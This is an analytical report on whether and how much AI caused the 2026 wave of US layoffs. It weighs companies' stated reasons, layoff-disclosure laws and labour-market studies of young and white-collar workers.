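A company adopting AI looks better than one losing revenue or making bad strategic decisions, as the University of Sydney's *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (2026) points out. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has used the term "AI washing" for companies that blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, according to the same source. His remark is a little more persuasive because he sells AI and might have welcomed the credit, but he also has a reason to calm fears that his products destroy jobs.

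The same article suggests that Meta may be passing off an old failure as a gain from AI. In March Meta announced that it would close Horizon, its virtual-reality platform. Reality Labs, the division that developed it, had 15,000 employees in January. If many of the people Meta laid off had worked there, a failed product would explain their layoffs better than AI does. Meta hasn't published a breakdown showing how many of them did.

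### Whether investors reward it

Mark Ma, who teaches business at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied how investors and employees respond to AI layoffs. They collected hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years, thousands of financial reports, and millions of employee reviews from Glassdoor. Ma describes the results in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). The team's AI Sentiment Tracker covers more than 3,200 firms, according to the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*.

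Ma's team found that announcements of AI-related job cuts rose along with announcements of AI investments. Ma concludes that managers treat cutting staff as part of their AI strategy. Managers who have spent heavily on AI are under pressure to show a return, and lowering payroll is the quickest way to show one. Some companies laid people off before they invested, to free up the money, as Oracle seems to have done.

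But AI washing would also produce this correlation. A chief executive who likes to talk about AI will announce more AI projects and be quicker to credit AI for a layoff, whatever the real cause. The companies that cut staff first are better evidence for Ma's view, because the order of events doesn't depend on how anyone described them.

On average, share prices hardly moved when companies announced these layoffs. The reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases. Block, whose shares jumped more than 20%, was an exception. If investors don't reward AI layoffs, the usual explanation for AI washing, that companies blame AI to please investors, looks weaker.

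But executives may still be tempted to blame AI for layoffs even if the average share-price reaction is near zero. If one company's shares rise 20% and nine others fall 2%, the average gain is only 0.2%, but executives may well remember the one that rose. They may also be comparing AI with a worse explanation. Suppose a company's shares would fall 5% if it blamed a layoff on weak sales and wouldn't move if it blamed AI. Blaming AI would then spare it the 5% fall, even though the measured reaction would be zero. To measure the benefit of AI washing, researchers would have to compare similar layoffs for which companies gave different reasons.

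The business channel CNBC tracked share prices for longer, at 23 companies that had tied layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their announcement-day price, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading* (2026). Those 13 had fallen by about 25% on average. Salesforce was down about 32% and Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers, was down 54%.

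This is weak evidence that investors punish AI layoffs. If each share price were as likely to rise as to fall, at least 13 of the 23 would fall about a third of the time. The sell-off in software shares that hit Atlassian could also have hurt Salesforce and Fiverr, even if they had cut no jobs. The tally does suggest that any reward for crediting AI often doesn't last.

### Why a company might deny AI's role

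Andy Challenger said in August that citing AI as the reason for layoffs "can win over investors while pushing current and prospective employees away", according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Staff who think AI is taking jobs may look for work elsewhere or refuse to use the new tools. Other employees may doubt the explanation. *The Majority of Employees See ‘AI Layoffs’ As an Excuse* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of workers in a Harris Poll survey thought employers often used "AI layoffs" as an excuse for cutting costs.

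Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports that 27.5% of AI-related Glassdoor reviews were negative at companies whose leaders talked about AI more than the company used it, compared with 7.2% at companies where the reverse was true. A company that attributes layoffs to AI before it has working tools would therefore risk the worst reaction. Glassdoor's own analysis found that 53% of comments about AI in 2026 were negative, so the two studies must have classified reviews differently or looked at different companies. A quarter of the reviews that listed AI as a drawback of the job also mentioned layoffs.

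Ma's team found that companies whose employees felt worse about AI were also less productive, but managers' feelings about AI were not linked to productivity. Ma thinks fear of layoffs makes people work less well with AI. Low productivity could also cause the fear, since people at a struggling company have more reason to worry about their jobs.

Union contracts can give employers another reason to deny AI's role. The New York State Nurses Association filed a grievance over the 12 nursing jobs at Montefiore. The hospital's new contract required it to meet union leaders if AI was replacing nurses, which gave the hospital a reason to deny that this was happening and the union an equally good reason to claim that it was.

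Epic had reasons to deny AI's role too. Sweeney was writing to staff he needed to keep, many of Epic's customers dislike AI, and Epic is private, so it had no public share price to lift. He lost nothing by denying that AI was involved, but it was embarrassing to admit that players had lost interest in Fortnite, and outside data confirm that they had. The admission therefore deserves more trust than the denial, although both come from the same memo.

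Andy Jassy's denial is harder to explain as self-interest. He told investors, the people most likely to be impressed by an AI explanation, that Amazon's October 2025 cuts weren't really AI-driven. He also gave up an easy excuse by blaming layers of management that had built up while he ran the company. This makes his statement more believable than Sweeney's, though it covers only the cuts Amazon had made by then.

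### How Challenger sorts the cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas has to sort all these statements into a single table of reasons. The firm counted Visa's efficiency push under AI, though it could reasonably have chosen cost-cutting. If it included all of the roughly 2,600 jobs, Visa accounted for almost a quarter of the 10,970 cuts attributed to AI in July. Without those jobs, the AI total would have been about 8,370, only slightly more than the 7,960 cuts that employers attributed to market and economic conditions.

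Challenger had less evidence in the Montefiore case. The software came from Datavant, which advertises its AI tools, but Challenger couldn't confirm that the product used AI. The firm reserves its "possibly AI" category for such cuts, where the employer blames new technology and only hints at AI. The union's press release wasn't enough for Challenger to attribute the 12 job cuts to AI.

These judgements are cautious, but they still depend on how openly an employer talks. Challenger put 20,219 cuts in the "possibly AI" category in all of 2025, but only the 12 Montefiore jobs in the first seven months of 2026. That drop fits Andy Challenger's statement that companies had gone from hedging about AI to "aggressively citing it".

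Part of the rise in cuts attributed to AI may therefore come from employers becoming more willing to name it. Employers named AI for 54,836 cuts in all of 2025 and for 112,713 from January through July 2026, an increase of 106%. Including the "possibly AI" cuts in both periods lowers the increase to 50%, which is still large, especially since it compares seven months with twelve.

Challenger also allows only one reason per cut, so the rows in its July table add up to exactly 477,033, the total for the year so far. If AI and weak sales both contributed to a layoff, Challenger has to count all of the jobs under one of them. Restructuring and cost-cutting together accounted for 92,178 cuts by July, some of which probably happened partly because of AI. Some of the 112,713 cuts listed under AI must also have had other causes.

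### New York's question on layoff notices

Employers might be more careful to tell the truth when they report to a government. Since March 2025, employers that file a WARN notice in New York have had to say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if so, name the technology. By May 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had answered yes, according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). The reasons they gave included economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy and relocation.

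Companies were much more willing to mention AI to investors. Economists at Goldman Sachs studied the earnings calls of nearly all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Fortune (2025) reports that the AI-related share of layoffs discussed on those calls rose to just above 15% during 2025. These companies are much larger than most employers that file in New York, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between 15% and zero is large.

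The New York question covers technology of any sort, including warehouse robots as well as AI. If technology had contributed to layoffs at only one company in fifty, and every company had answered truthfully, there would be about a 4% chance that none of 160 companies would answer yes. Some employers very probably left the box empty when they should have ticked it.

The companies may not have been lying. The National Law Review notes that New York never changed the text of its WARN law, so employers may be unsure whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, and whether technology must be the only cause. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) calls the checkbox mandatory. Both could be right if the form requires an answer that the law doesn't mention.

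Answering yes also doesn't benefit the employer. Unions and journalists read WARN notices, but few investors do. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) quotes the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb as saying that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The empty boxes are therefore poor evidence that AI played no part. Finding a company that publicly credited AI for a layoff but answered no about the same layoff in New York would be more revealing.

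The question also misses small layoffs. In New York, a layoff usually counts as a mass layoff only if it affects at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of the site's workforce, or at least 250 employees. The 12 nursing jobs at Montefiore would have been far too few to qualify.

### What securities law can punish

Listed companies can get into legal trouble if they mislead investors about something important. Shareholders who sue for fraud generally have to show that a statement was false, that the company knew this or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. Companies also have to report layoffs to the Securities and Exchange Commission when they are part of a plan with material costs, and describe what led to them. Lucid's filings therefore deserve more weight than a memo or a social media post.

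This threat works best against specific factual claims. Snap stated in a filing that AI generated at least 65% of its new code, which its own records could prove or disprove. Dorsey's claim that small teams with AI can do more is mostly an opinion about the future, and US law gives companies considerable protection for forecasts if they include proper warnings. A company can also satisfy the disclosure rule with a vague phrase about efficiency that is hard to prove false.

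Shareholders would have a stronger case against a company that attributed layoffs to AI to hide falling sales than against one that did so to hide past over-hiring. If the bad results came out and the shares dropped, shareholders could argue that the company had concealed the real reason for the layoffs. They would find it harder to show a loss from hidden over-hiring, because investors could already see how fast the company's workforce had grown. Securities law is therefore likely to discourage AI washing more when it hides business trouble than when it hides a hiring mistake.

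The SEC has punished a different kind of AI washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 in total over false claims about their use of AI. Those cases were about whether the firms had the technology they advertised, which is much easier to establish than why a company laid someone off.

Securities law does less to discourage false denials that AI played a role in layoffs. Epic has no publicly traded shares, so the market can't react to what Sweeney says about AI. Shareholders of a listed company could sue successfully over a false denial only if they could show that AI's role mattered to the share price.

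### New laws and bills

Connecticut and California have gone further than New York by writing the question into law. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has required employers that give the state notice of a mass layoff or plant closing to disclose whether it is related to their use of AI or another technological change, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. The rule covers only layoffs large enough to fall under the federal WARN Act, the National Law Review reports.

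California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a similar law, SB 951, on 30 September. When AI or other automated technology causes a layoff, employers must add disclosures to the notice the state already requires, but the size thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties stay the same, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The law takes effect in July 2027, Giella reports, and the state will then publish a quarterly summary of these layoffs.

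Lawmakers narrowed the California bill before passing it. According to the law firm Ogletree, an early version required 90 days' notice when AI eliminated the jobs of 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was fewer. By June, the threshold was 50 workers and AI had to be the only cause (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

Whether AI caused a layoff can depend on how the question is worded. For example, a payroll-software company might cut 100 jobs, 60 of which it would have cut without AI. Without AI, the company would still have had layoffs, but it would have cut 40 fewer jobs.

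| Rule | Required link to AI or other technology | Would the company have to report it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York's form | It contributed to the layoffs | Yes |
| Connecticut's law | The layoffs are related to it | Yes |
| California's early bill | It caused the job losses "in whole or primarily" | Yes, if the 40 extra cuts count separately |
| California's June bill | It caused the layoff of 50 or more workers "in whole" | No |

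Under a test like the June bill's, employers could truthfully leave out most layoffs with mixed causes. That version also required AI to replace or automate the jobs, so it would have excluded people Oracle laid off to pay for data centres. A broad test like Connecticut's covers more cases but gives the state less information, because a yes could mean that AI was the entire reason for the layoffs or almost none of it.

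Under a bill that both houses of the legislature passed in June, New York businesses with more than 50 employees may also have to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August the bill's sponsors urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Annual reports could reveal gradual changes that never trigger a layoff notice, though companies would still judge AI's effects themselves.

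Another New York bill, the "automation displacement protection act", would make employers describe the tasks they are automating and name the AI system's supplier. Workers, unions and the state could check those details much more easily than a ticked box. But the bill would also entitle affected workers to 90 days of continued employment or equivalent pay, or to retraining. An employer could avoid that expense by claiming AI played only a small part. To discourage this, the bill includes fines of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations, so its effect on honesty would depend on how often the state investigated.

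Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026. Neither had become law by early December. Under the Senate bill, Giella reports, employers, including federal agencies, would have to report AI-linked layoffs to the Labor Department, and the public could read the compiled results. Employers' answers would be easier to compare under a single national definition than under three states' different questions. Sara Jacobs, one of the House sponsors, also wants data on changes in hiring, which could cover cases like the 300 openings Snap closed.

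## What labour-market data show about AI and layoffs

Besides companies' own explanations, there are several sources of evidence about AI and jobs. Government surveys count hires and layoffs, payroll records show who works in which jobs, and central banks have asked executives how AI affected their companies. Most of this evidence suggests that AI had little effect on total employment through early 2026. Its clearest effect may be on hiring, especially of young people, which layoff counts don't measure.

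### Layoffs in the official statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of employers counts hires and quits as well as layoffs. Its layoff figure includes people fired for poor performance and temporary workers whose jobs ended. Employers don't give reasons, so the survey can show whether layoffs rose but not whether AI caused them.

Layoffs were low across the economy in 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and Discharges* records 1.64 million to 1.79 million a month from May through September. Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) reports that employers laid off 1% of all workers in October, a rate near historic lows.

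Employers laid off about 1.7 million people a month from January through November, or roughly 19 million in total. The 142,393 planned cuts they attributed to AI in those months would be less than 1% of that total, even if all of them went ahead.

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October that the labour data did not show AI replacing workers "en masse". The national figures support her view, but they are too imprecise to show a smaller effect. Total layoffs had to change by at least 237,000 between April and May for the change to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026). That is six times the number of cuts employers attributed to AI in May, the highest monthly total of the year.

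Tech layoffs should be easier to see in the information sector, which employs just under 3 million people and includes software publishers, web platforms, telecoms, broadcasters and film studios. The sector is an imperfect match for the tech industry because the bureau counts computer makers such as Dell under manufacturing, and most firms that write custom software under professional services.

The sector's layoff rate was 2.5% in January 2026 and 2.0% in February, according to YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges Rate*, which republishes the official series. In February 2025 it was 1.1%, close to its long-term average. The 0.9-point increase from that February to the next amounts to about 26,000 more people laid off in one month. Workers in this sector therefore seem to have lost their jobs at an unusually high rate in early 2026, while the national rate stayed low.

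But the figures for a sector this small are noisy. Between April and May, its rate had to move by 0.7 points for the change to be statistically significant. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sets separate thresholds for comparisons with a year earlier, but they are about the same in most industries, so the February increase from a year earlier appears barely significant. Film studios can also move the rate, because they hire crews for one production and let them go when it ends.

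In May, when tech companies announced 38,242 cuts, the information sector's layoff rate fell by 0.2 percentage points. Both figures can be right, because companies may make the cuts months later, abroad, or in other sectors of the official statistics. Twelve-month totals remove some of this noise. Poleg's *Layoffs, trailing 12 months* uses them through June 2026 and describes layoffs overall as fairly stable and the information sector as "the more unusual part of the picture".

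### What executives report about their own companies

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives estimated how AI had changed employment and productivity (sales per employee) at their own firms over the past three years, and forecast how it would change them over the next three.

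The executives were asked specifically about AI, so their answers separate its effect from those of interest rates and over-hiring, at least in their own judgement. They were also answering a central bank or a university rather than investors or staff, so they had less reason to exaggerate or deny AI's role. In the American and British panels, executives' earlier forecasts of their firms' headcount had closely matched the later results.

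| Country | Firms reporting no effect on jobs | Average effect on jobs | Firms reporting no effect on productivity | Expected productivity gain over three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 89% | −0.09% | 91% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 89% | −0.14% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% | 79% | 0.9% |

The estimated US effect of 0.09% amounts to roughly 120,000 of about 135 million private-sector jobs. That is more than twice the 54,836 cuts that employers attributed to AI in all of 2025, so the survey doesn't contradict those announcements. The average is very rough because executives chose from ranges, and the researchers counted any small change as 2.5% and any large one as 7.5%.

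The productivity answers are harder to reconcile with AI replacing large numbers of tech workers by then. British information and communications firms reported a gain of only 0.8% over three years, one of the largest of any industry. A company whose staff produce 0.8% more can do the same work with about 0.8% fewer people, a far smaller reduction than Atlassian's 10% cut or Block's 40%.

But a few firms could have had much larger gains than the average, and the survey ended before most of the 2026 layoffs. Its main weakness as evidence about tech is that a sample of about 1,000 US firms may include none of the few giant companies that made so many of the cuts.

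National productivity figures don't settle the question either. Mark Ma argues in Fortune that remote work or other factors explain productivity growth since 2021 better than AI does, and one of those factors is downsizing in tech. If a company lays off a tenth of its staff and its sales stay the same, sales per employee rise by 11% whether or not it uses AI.

Executives expected much larger effects in future. On average, American executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 1.2% over the next three years. British executives expected a 1.4% reduction, up from 0.8% in early 2025. In a separate survey, American workers instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

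Yotzov and colleagues also asked some of the British executives who expected cuts how they would make them. About two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, though this split is approximate because only a sixth of the British sample was eligible for the question. A 1.2% reduction at American firms would remove about 1.6 million private-sector jobs in three years, or 45,000 a month. If those firms split their cuts the same way, only about 15,000 of those a month would involve existing staff leaving, which is less than 1% of monthly US layoffs.

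Some British executives may have attributed to AI job cuts that they were planning because of higher labour costs. The largest job losses executives expected from AI were in wholesale and retail, at 2%, and in hotels and restaurants, at 1.8%. Yet hotels and restaurants expected AI to do little for their productivity. Both industries had been hit hard when Britain raised employers' payroll taxes and the minimum wage in April 2025.

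A second survey, of nearly 750 corporate executives, also found little sign of near-term job losses across the economy. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforce, while smaller ones expected modest gains. Routine clerical roles were declining, and relative demand for skilled technical staff was rising. These findings are mostly expectations. The difference between large and small firms could arise partly because a growing small firm can use AI to take on more customers, while a large one may have few new customers to find.

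### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Researchers can also look for AI's effect without asking executives, by comparing jobs with high and low exposure to AI. Exposure means how much AI could change a job. They usually measure it by splitting each job into tasks and having a person or an AI model judge which tasks AI could do. Programming and customer service score high, and roofing scores low.

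Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, applied this method to payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The November 2025 version, with data through September, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers was stable, and companies adjusted mainly by employing fewer people rather than cutting pay.

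A relative fall of 16% compares employment in the exposed occupations with employment in the less exposed ones, so the share of jobs lost can be smaller. If employment in the less exposed occupations grew by 10%, a 7.6% fall in the exposed ones would produce a relative fall of 16%.

The study accounts for interest rates and over-hiring better than most because it controls for shocks to each firm. A company that can't borrow cheaply may hire fewer people in every department, but that would reduce jobs more and less exposed to AI alike, so the comparison would show no difference between them. The result also holds when tech companies are excluded, and when jobs that people can do remotely are excluded. The fall was mostly in occupations where AI tends to do the work itself instead of helping someone do it, and there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would affect those occupations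 more than others.

However, the method can't control for a shock that affects one occupation more than another inside the same firm. If banks and retailers hired too many programmers in 2021 but not too many warehouse staff, they would later cut back on programmers, with or without AI. The tax rule that made American software developers more expensive from 2022 also hit an occupation exposed to AI, inside and outside the tech industry, though it wouldn't explain a fall in customer-service jobs. The records also end before the 2026 layoffs and cover only employers that use ADP.

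McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization* describes a March study by Anthropic that supports the finding about young workers. Anthropic found slower hiring of younger workers into some AI-exposed roles, but only a limited effect on unemployment.

The US advocacy group TechEquity is sceptical of exposure research. Its *AI & Jobs* reviewed 28 widely cited studies and found that 13 concluded AI was displacing many workers or would do so, 13 found the effect unclear, and two predicted that new jobs would make up for the losses. More than half of the first group relied on an AI model to judge what AI could do. TechEquity also objects that AI's ability to do some of a worker's tasks doesn't mean an employer will replace the worker, and that these studies can't separate AI from other reasons for layoffs.

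The last criticism is too strong when applied to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who control for causes that affect a whole company. Their result also depends less on accurate exposure scores than a forecast does. Random errors in the scores would put some barely affected jobs in the exposed group, which would usually make the measured gap too small. TechEquity's tally combines forecasts with measurements, so readers can't tell from it how many studies found job losses that had already happened.

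The Yale Budget Lab tracks changes across the whole workforce, using a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households. It estimates what share of workers would have to change occupation to restore the mix of jobs at ChatGPT's release. If AI were displacing many workers, that share should rise unusually fast. In the lab's first results, from October 2025, the mix had changed only about one percentage point more than it did over a similar period in the early years of the internet, and some of the shift had begun before ChatGPT. This is good evidence against sudden, widespread disruption by that date. But the measure would hardly change if companies kept their experienced programmers and stopped hiring new ones, because programmers would still make up nearly the same share of the workforce.

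Some studies of other groups found sharply different effects. Yotzov and colleagues cite work by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found almost no effect on Danish workers' earnings or employment as of 2024. They also cite Teutloff and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50% and raised demand for freelance machine-learning programming by 24%. Freelancers would probably feel the effect first, because a client can stop ordering translations overnight, while an employer has to decide whether to dismiss someone or leave a post empty.

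### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a study of American white-collar work. RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, has backing from two dozen major companies and philanthropies, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

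If white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, the country would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, according to researchers cited in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). It has about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" rather than losing jobs to layoffs.

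The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. The gap disappears if trend growth in white-collar employment was about two thirds of a percentage point a year slower after 2019 than before. Rising retirements could easily cause a slowdown of that size. The fall of 700,000 is firmer evidence of a problem because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

AI probably didn't start the decline. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old, and few companies could have replaced office staff with it. Interest rates had just risen steeply, and the researchers say that higher rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap.

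Over-hiring can't easily explain all of it, though. Companies that hired too many people in 2021 should shrink to about the size they need, which would return employment to its old path. Employment has instead dropped 4.5% below that path. Either companies overcorrected, the path was too optimistic, or something else is holding down hiring.

The study's figures on job advertisements point more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. An average share of 20%, for example, would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%. The change is modest, and the average includes the boom years, when companies were unusually willing to train beginners. But the boom affected other industries too, and the entry-level share across the broader economy hardly changed.

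### How employment can fall without layoffs

An employer that uses AI for some of the work can shrink by not replacing everyone who quits. If the 1.5 million missing jobs had built up evenly since April 2023, employers would have made about 35,000 fewer white-collar hires a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) counts 5.1 million hires in July. Employers could therefore have produced the whole gap by reducing hiring by less than 1%, without having to announce it.

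National figures for the autumn show that employment can grow very little even when layoffs are low. In October employers hired 3.4% of their workforce, while 2.1% quit and 1% were laid off, Irwin reports. Retirements and other departures offset most of the remaining hires. In November employers cut 6,000 jobs, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

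Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4%. The rate comes from a separate survey of households and counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who can't find office work and takes a café job or stays at university doesn't raise it. To count the people who lost work to AI, researchers first have to establish who is unemployed. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) calls this surprisingly difficult.

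Layoff counts can therefore understate AI's effect, because they leave out unfilled posts like the 300 at Snap, or overstate it, because they don't subtract new hires. If a company lays off 1,000 support staff because of AI and hires 1,000 engineers to build AI products, a tracker adds 1,000 to its total, though the company employs as many people as before. The layoffs still matter because the support staff lost their jobs, but the count doesn't show whether total employment fell.

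### Companies that use AI heavily have grown

A study by Ramp, which sells spending-management software, and the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs found that companies that used AI heavily had been adding staff. Economists from the two firms matched about 22,000 American companies' payments to AI suppliers with monthly records of their workforces. The Jerusalem Post's *The dirty trick behind the massive tech layoffs* reports that companies with the highest AI spending increased their headcount by about 10% in the two years after adopting it, and their entry-level headcount by about 12%. Headcount fell by 0.6% at companies that used little or no AI.

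Measuring actual payments is better than asking executives whether they use AI, but the companies chose whether to buy it, which creates a selection problem. For example, a startup that has just raised $20 million from investors might hire 30 people and buy them all AI subscriptions, while another startup can afford neither. AI spending and hiring would then be correlated even if AI had no effect on hiring.

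To get around this, researchers would need to compare companies that were growing equally fast and had similar funding before one of them adopted AI. It would be even better to find a case where chance gave AI to only one group, such as a supplier offering it in one region first. Without such a comparison, a 10% increase could be consistent with AI having reduced hiring, because the heavy users might have grown by 15% without AI.

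Ramp's customers also differ from the companies behind the largest layoffs. A company that builds its own AI, as Meta does, could look like a light user in payment records. Ramp has an interest in the subject too, because an AI agent writes more than 60% of the code in its products and the company has kept hiring. The study does show that heavy AI use and rapid hiring can occur together in thousands of companies, which would be surprising if adopting AI usually led straight to layoffs. It can't support the broader claim made by Tal Aspir of the accounting firm BDO, who told The Jerusalem Post that the study confirms AI is a tool for empowering workers and not for replacing them.

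### Why the findings differ

Some of these results are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Nine in ten executives report no effect on jobs, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a 16% relative fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations. A company of 1,000 people might have 15 workers under 26 in such occupations. Losing 16% of them means two or three fewer people, so an executive could reasonably say that AI had made no difference to the company's headcount.

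The Ramp study finds entry-level staff growing by 12%, while the Stanford study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues finds young workers losing ground. Both could be right, because the Ramp study compares companies with each other and the Stanford study compares occupations while allowing for how each company is doing. In a company that is hiring in every occupation, the number of young programmers could still grow more slowly than the number of other young workers.

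In Ramp's data, entry-level engineering jobs at heavy AI users grew by 6.3%, about half as fast as entry-level jobs in general. Engineering as a whole grew by 7.3% and customer service by 6.3%, compared with 10.3% for sales. These differences call for some caution because nearly every department grew more slowly than the 10% average for whole companies, so the department figures can't simply add up to the company-wide one.

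The findings also differ partly because they cover different dates. The Danish results describe 2024, the Stanford payroll records stop in September 2025, and the executives answered by January 2026. AI tools improved a great deal during and after that period, so none of the three can rule out a larger effect during the 2026 layoffs.

Baslandze and colleagues report that large companies expect AI to reduce their staff, while small ones expect to grow. Layoff trackers mostly record large companies, whereas surveys and payment data include many small ones. AI could therefore have contributed to heavy cuts at Block and Visa while thousands of smaller companies using it added staff.

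The remaining disagreement is over how much of the weak white-collar hiring is due to AI rather than to interest rates and the end of the boom. The payroll study is the best evidence for AI's role, while the April 2023 turning point best supports the other causes. Both explanations could be right if high rates started the slowdown and AI later prolonged it.

The next year of hiring data could help separate AI's effect from other causes. Job openings rose by 214,000 in October 2026, to their highest rate since May 2024. Irwin reports gains of 162,000 in finance and insurance and 108,000 in professional and business services, so openings in the rest of the economy must have fallen. Those two fields seem among the most vulnerable to AI, so a lasting recovery in them would suggest that interest rates and the hiring hangover had been the larger problem. But one month of higher openings isn't a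 recovery, and the hiring rate didn't rise. If companies keep advertising office jobs but fill few of them, or fill them only with experienced people, AI will be the more likely explanation.

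## How much of the wave can be attributed to AI

An estimate of AI's share of the 2026 layoffs has to start from the reasons employers gave, because surveys and payroll records don't show why particular people lost their jobs. Across all US industries, employers named AI for about a fifth of announced job cuts. In tech the share is almost certainly higher. A reasonable guess is that AI caused a bit under half of the tech cuts if layoffs made to pay for AI count, and about a fifth if they don't.

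### What employers named

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) has the most recent full table of reasons, covering 529,914 cuts announced from January through August. The table below sorts these cuts by how much the stated reason reveals about AI, with the July figures for comparison.

| What the employer named | Through July | Through August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 112,713 (24%) | 116,175 (22%) |
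| A specific other cause: closing, lost contract, merger, bankruptcy, falling demand, financial loss, end of the electric-car tax credit | 161,416 (34%) | 173,490 (33%) |
| A broad reason that could include AI: market and economic conditions, restructuring, cost-cutting, buyouts | 192,072 (40%) | 225,276 (43%) |
| Anything else, or no reason | 10,832 (2%) | 14,973 (3%) |

Challenger uses very narrow categories when employers supply them. The last row includes 2,500 jobs lost to a cattle shortage and 87 to bird flu. But the largest categories are vague. Restructuring accounted for 20,044 cuts in January, and Amazon's 16,000 are probably most of them, since the company blamed management layers and bureaucracy. If Amazon's managers also expected AI to do some of the work, the table wouldn't show it.

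Some of the specific causes are ambiguous too. A lost contract is fairly clear. The parcel company UPS said in January that it would cut up to 30,000 jobs as it delivered fewer packages for Amazon, which has little to do with AI. But a closing can have many causes. If a company shuts a call centre because a chatbot now answers the questions, those cuts could be counted as closings. Closings account for 91,373 cuts. If they are grouped with the broad reasons, the share of cuts with a clear cause other than AI falls from 33% to 15%, and the ambiguous share rises to 60%.

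Epic's layoffs are also hard to classify. Challenger could have listed them under falling demand, financial loss or cost-cutting, depending on which sentence of Sweeney's memo it relied on.

Employers had named AI as the reason for 142,393 of the 692,510 job cuts announced by the end of November, or 21%, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the most common reason by October, with 130,531 cuts. Employers also cited those conditions for a third of November's cuts, which brings their total to about 155,000, or 22% of the year's cuts.

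AI's share of layoffs in a single month can be misleading. It was 7% in January, 26% in April, 40% in May, 3% in October and 28% in November. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* used the April figure, which was accurate but higher than the share for the year.

The share of announced job cuts that employers attribute to AI has more than quadrupled since 2025, partly because other cuts fell, especially in government. Employers attributed 54,694 cuts to AI through November 2025, about 5% of the total, according to Blumenfeld. The 2026 figure, 142,393, is 2.6 times as large. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, it would have been 12% of the total.

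### Why the tech share is different

The 21% covers hospitals, food producers and government agencies as well as tech companies. Challenger publishes cuts by reason and by industry, but not the reasons for each industry. Anyone calculating the tech share therefore has to use totals that only partly overlap.

The totals set an upper limit on AI's share of tech cuts. Employers attributed 112,713 cuts to AI through July, and tech companies announced 149,023 cuts in the same months. If every AI-attributed cut had been in tech, AI's share would have been 76%. The true share could be higher only if employers gave other reasons for cuts that AI caused.

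At most 126,910 of the 178,450 tech cuts through November, or 71%, were attributed to AI. In any month, AI-attributed tech cuts can't exceed either the AI total or the tech total, so this limit is the sum of the smaller total for each month, with January and February combined. For example, the AI total was smaller in October, at 1,265, and the tech total was smaller in November, at 6,949. Any AI-attributed cuts beyond the 126,910 must have been outside tech.

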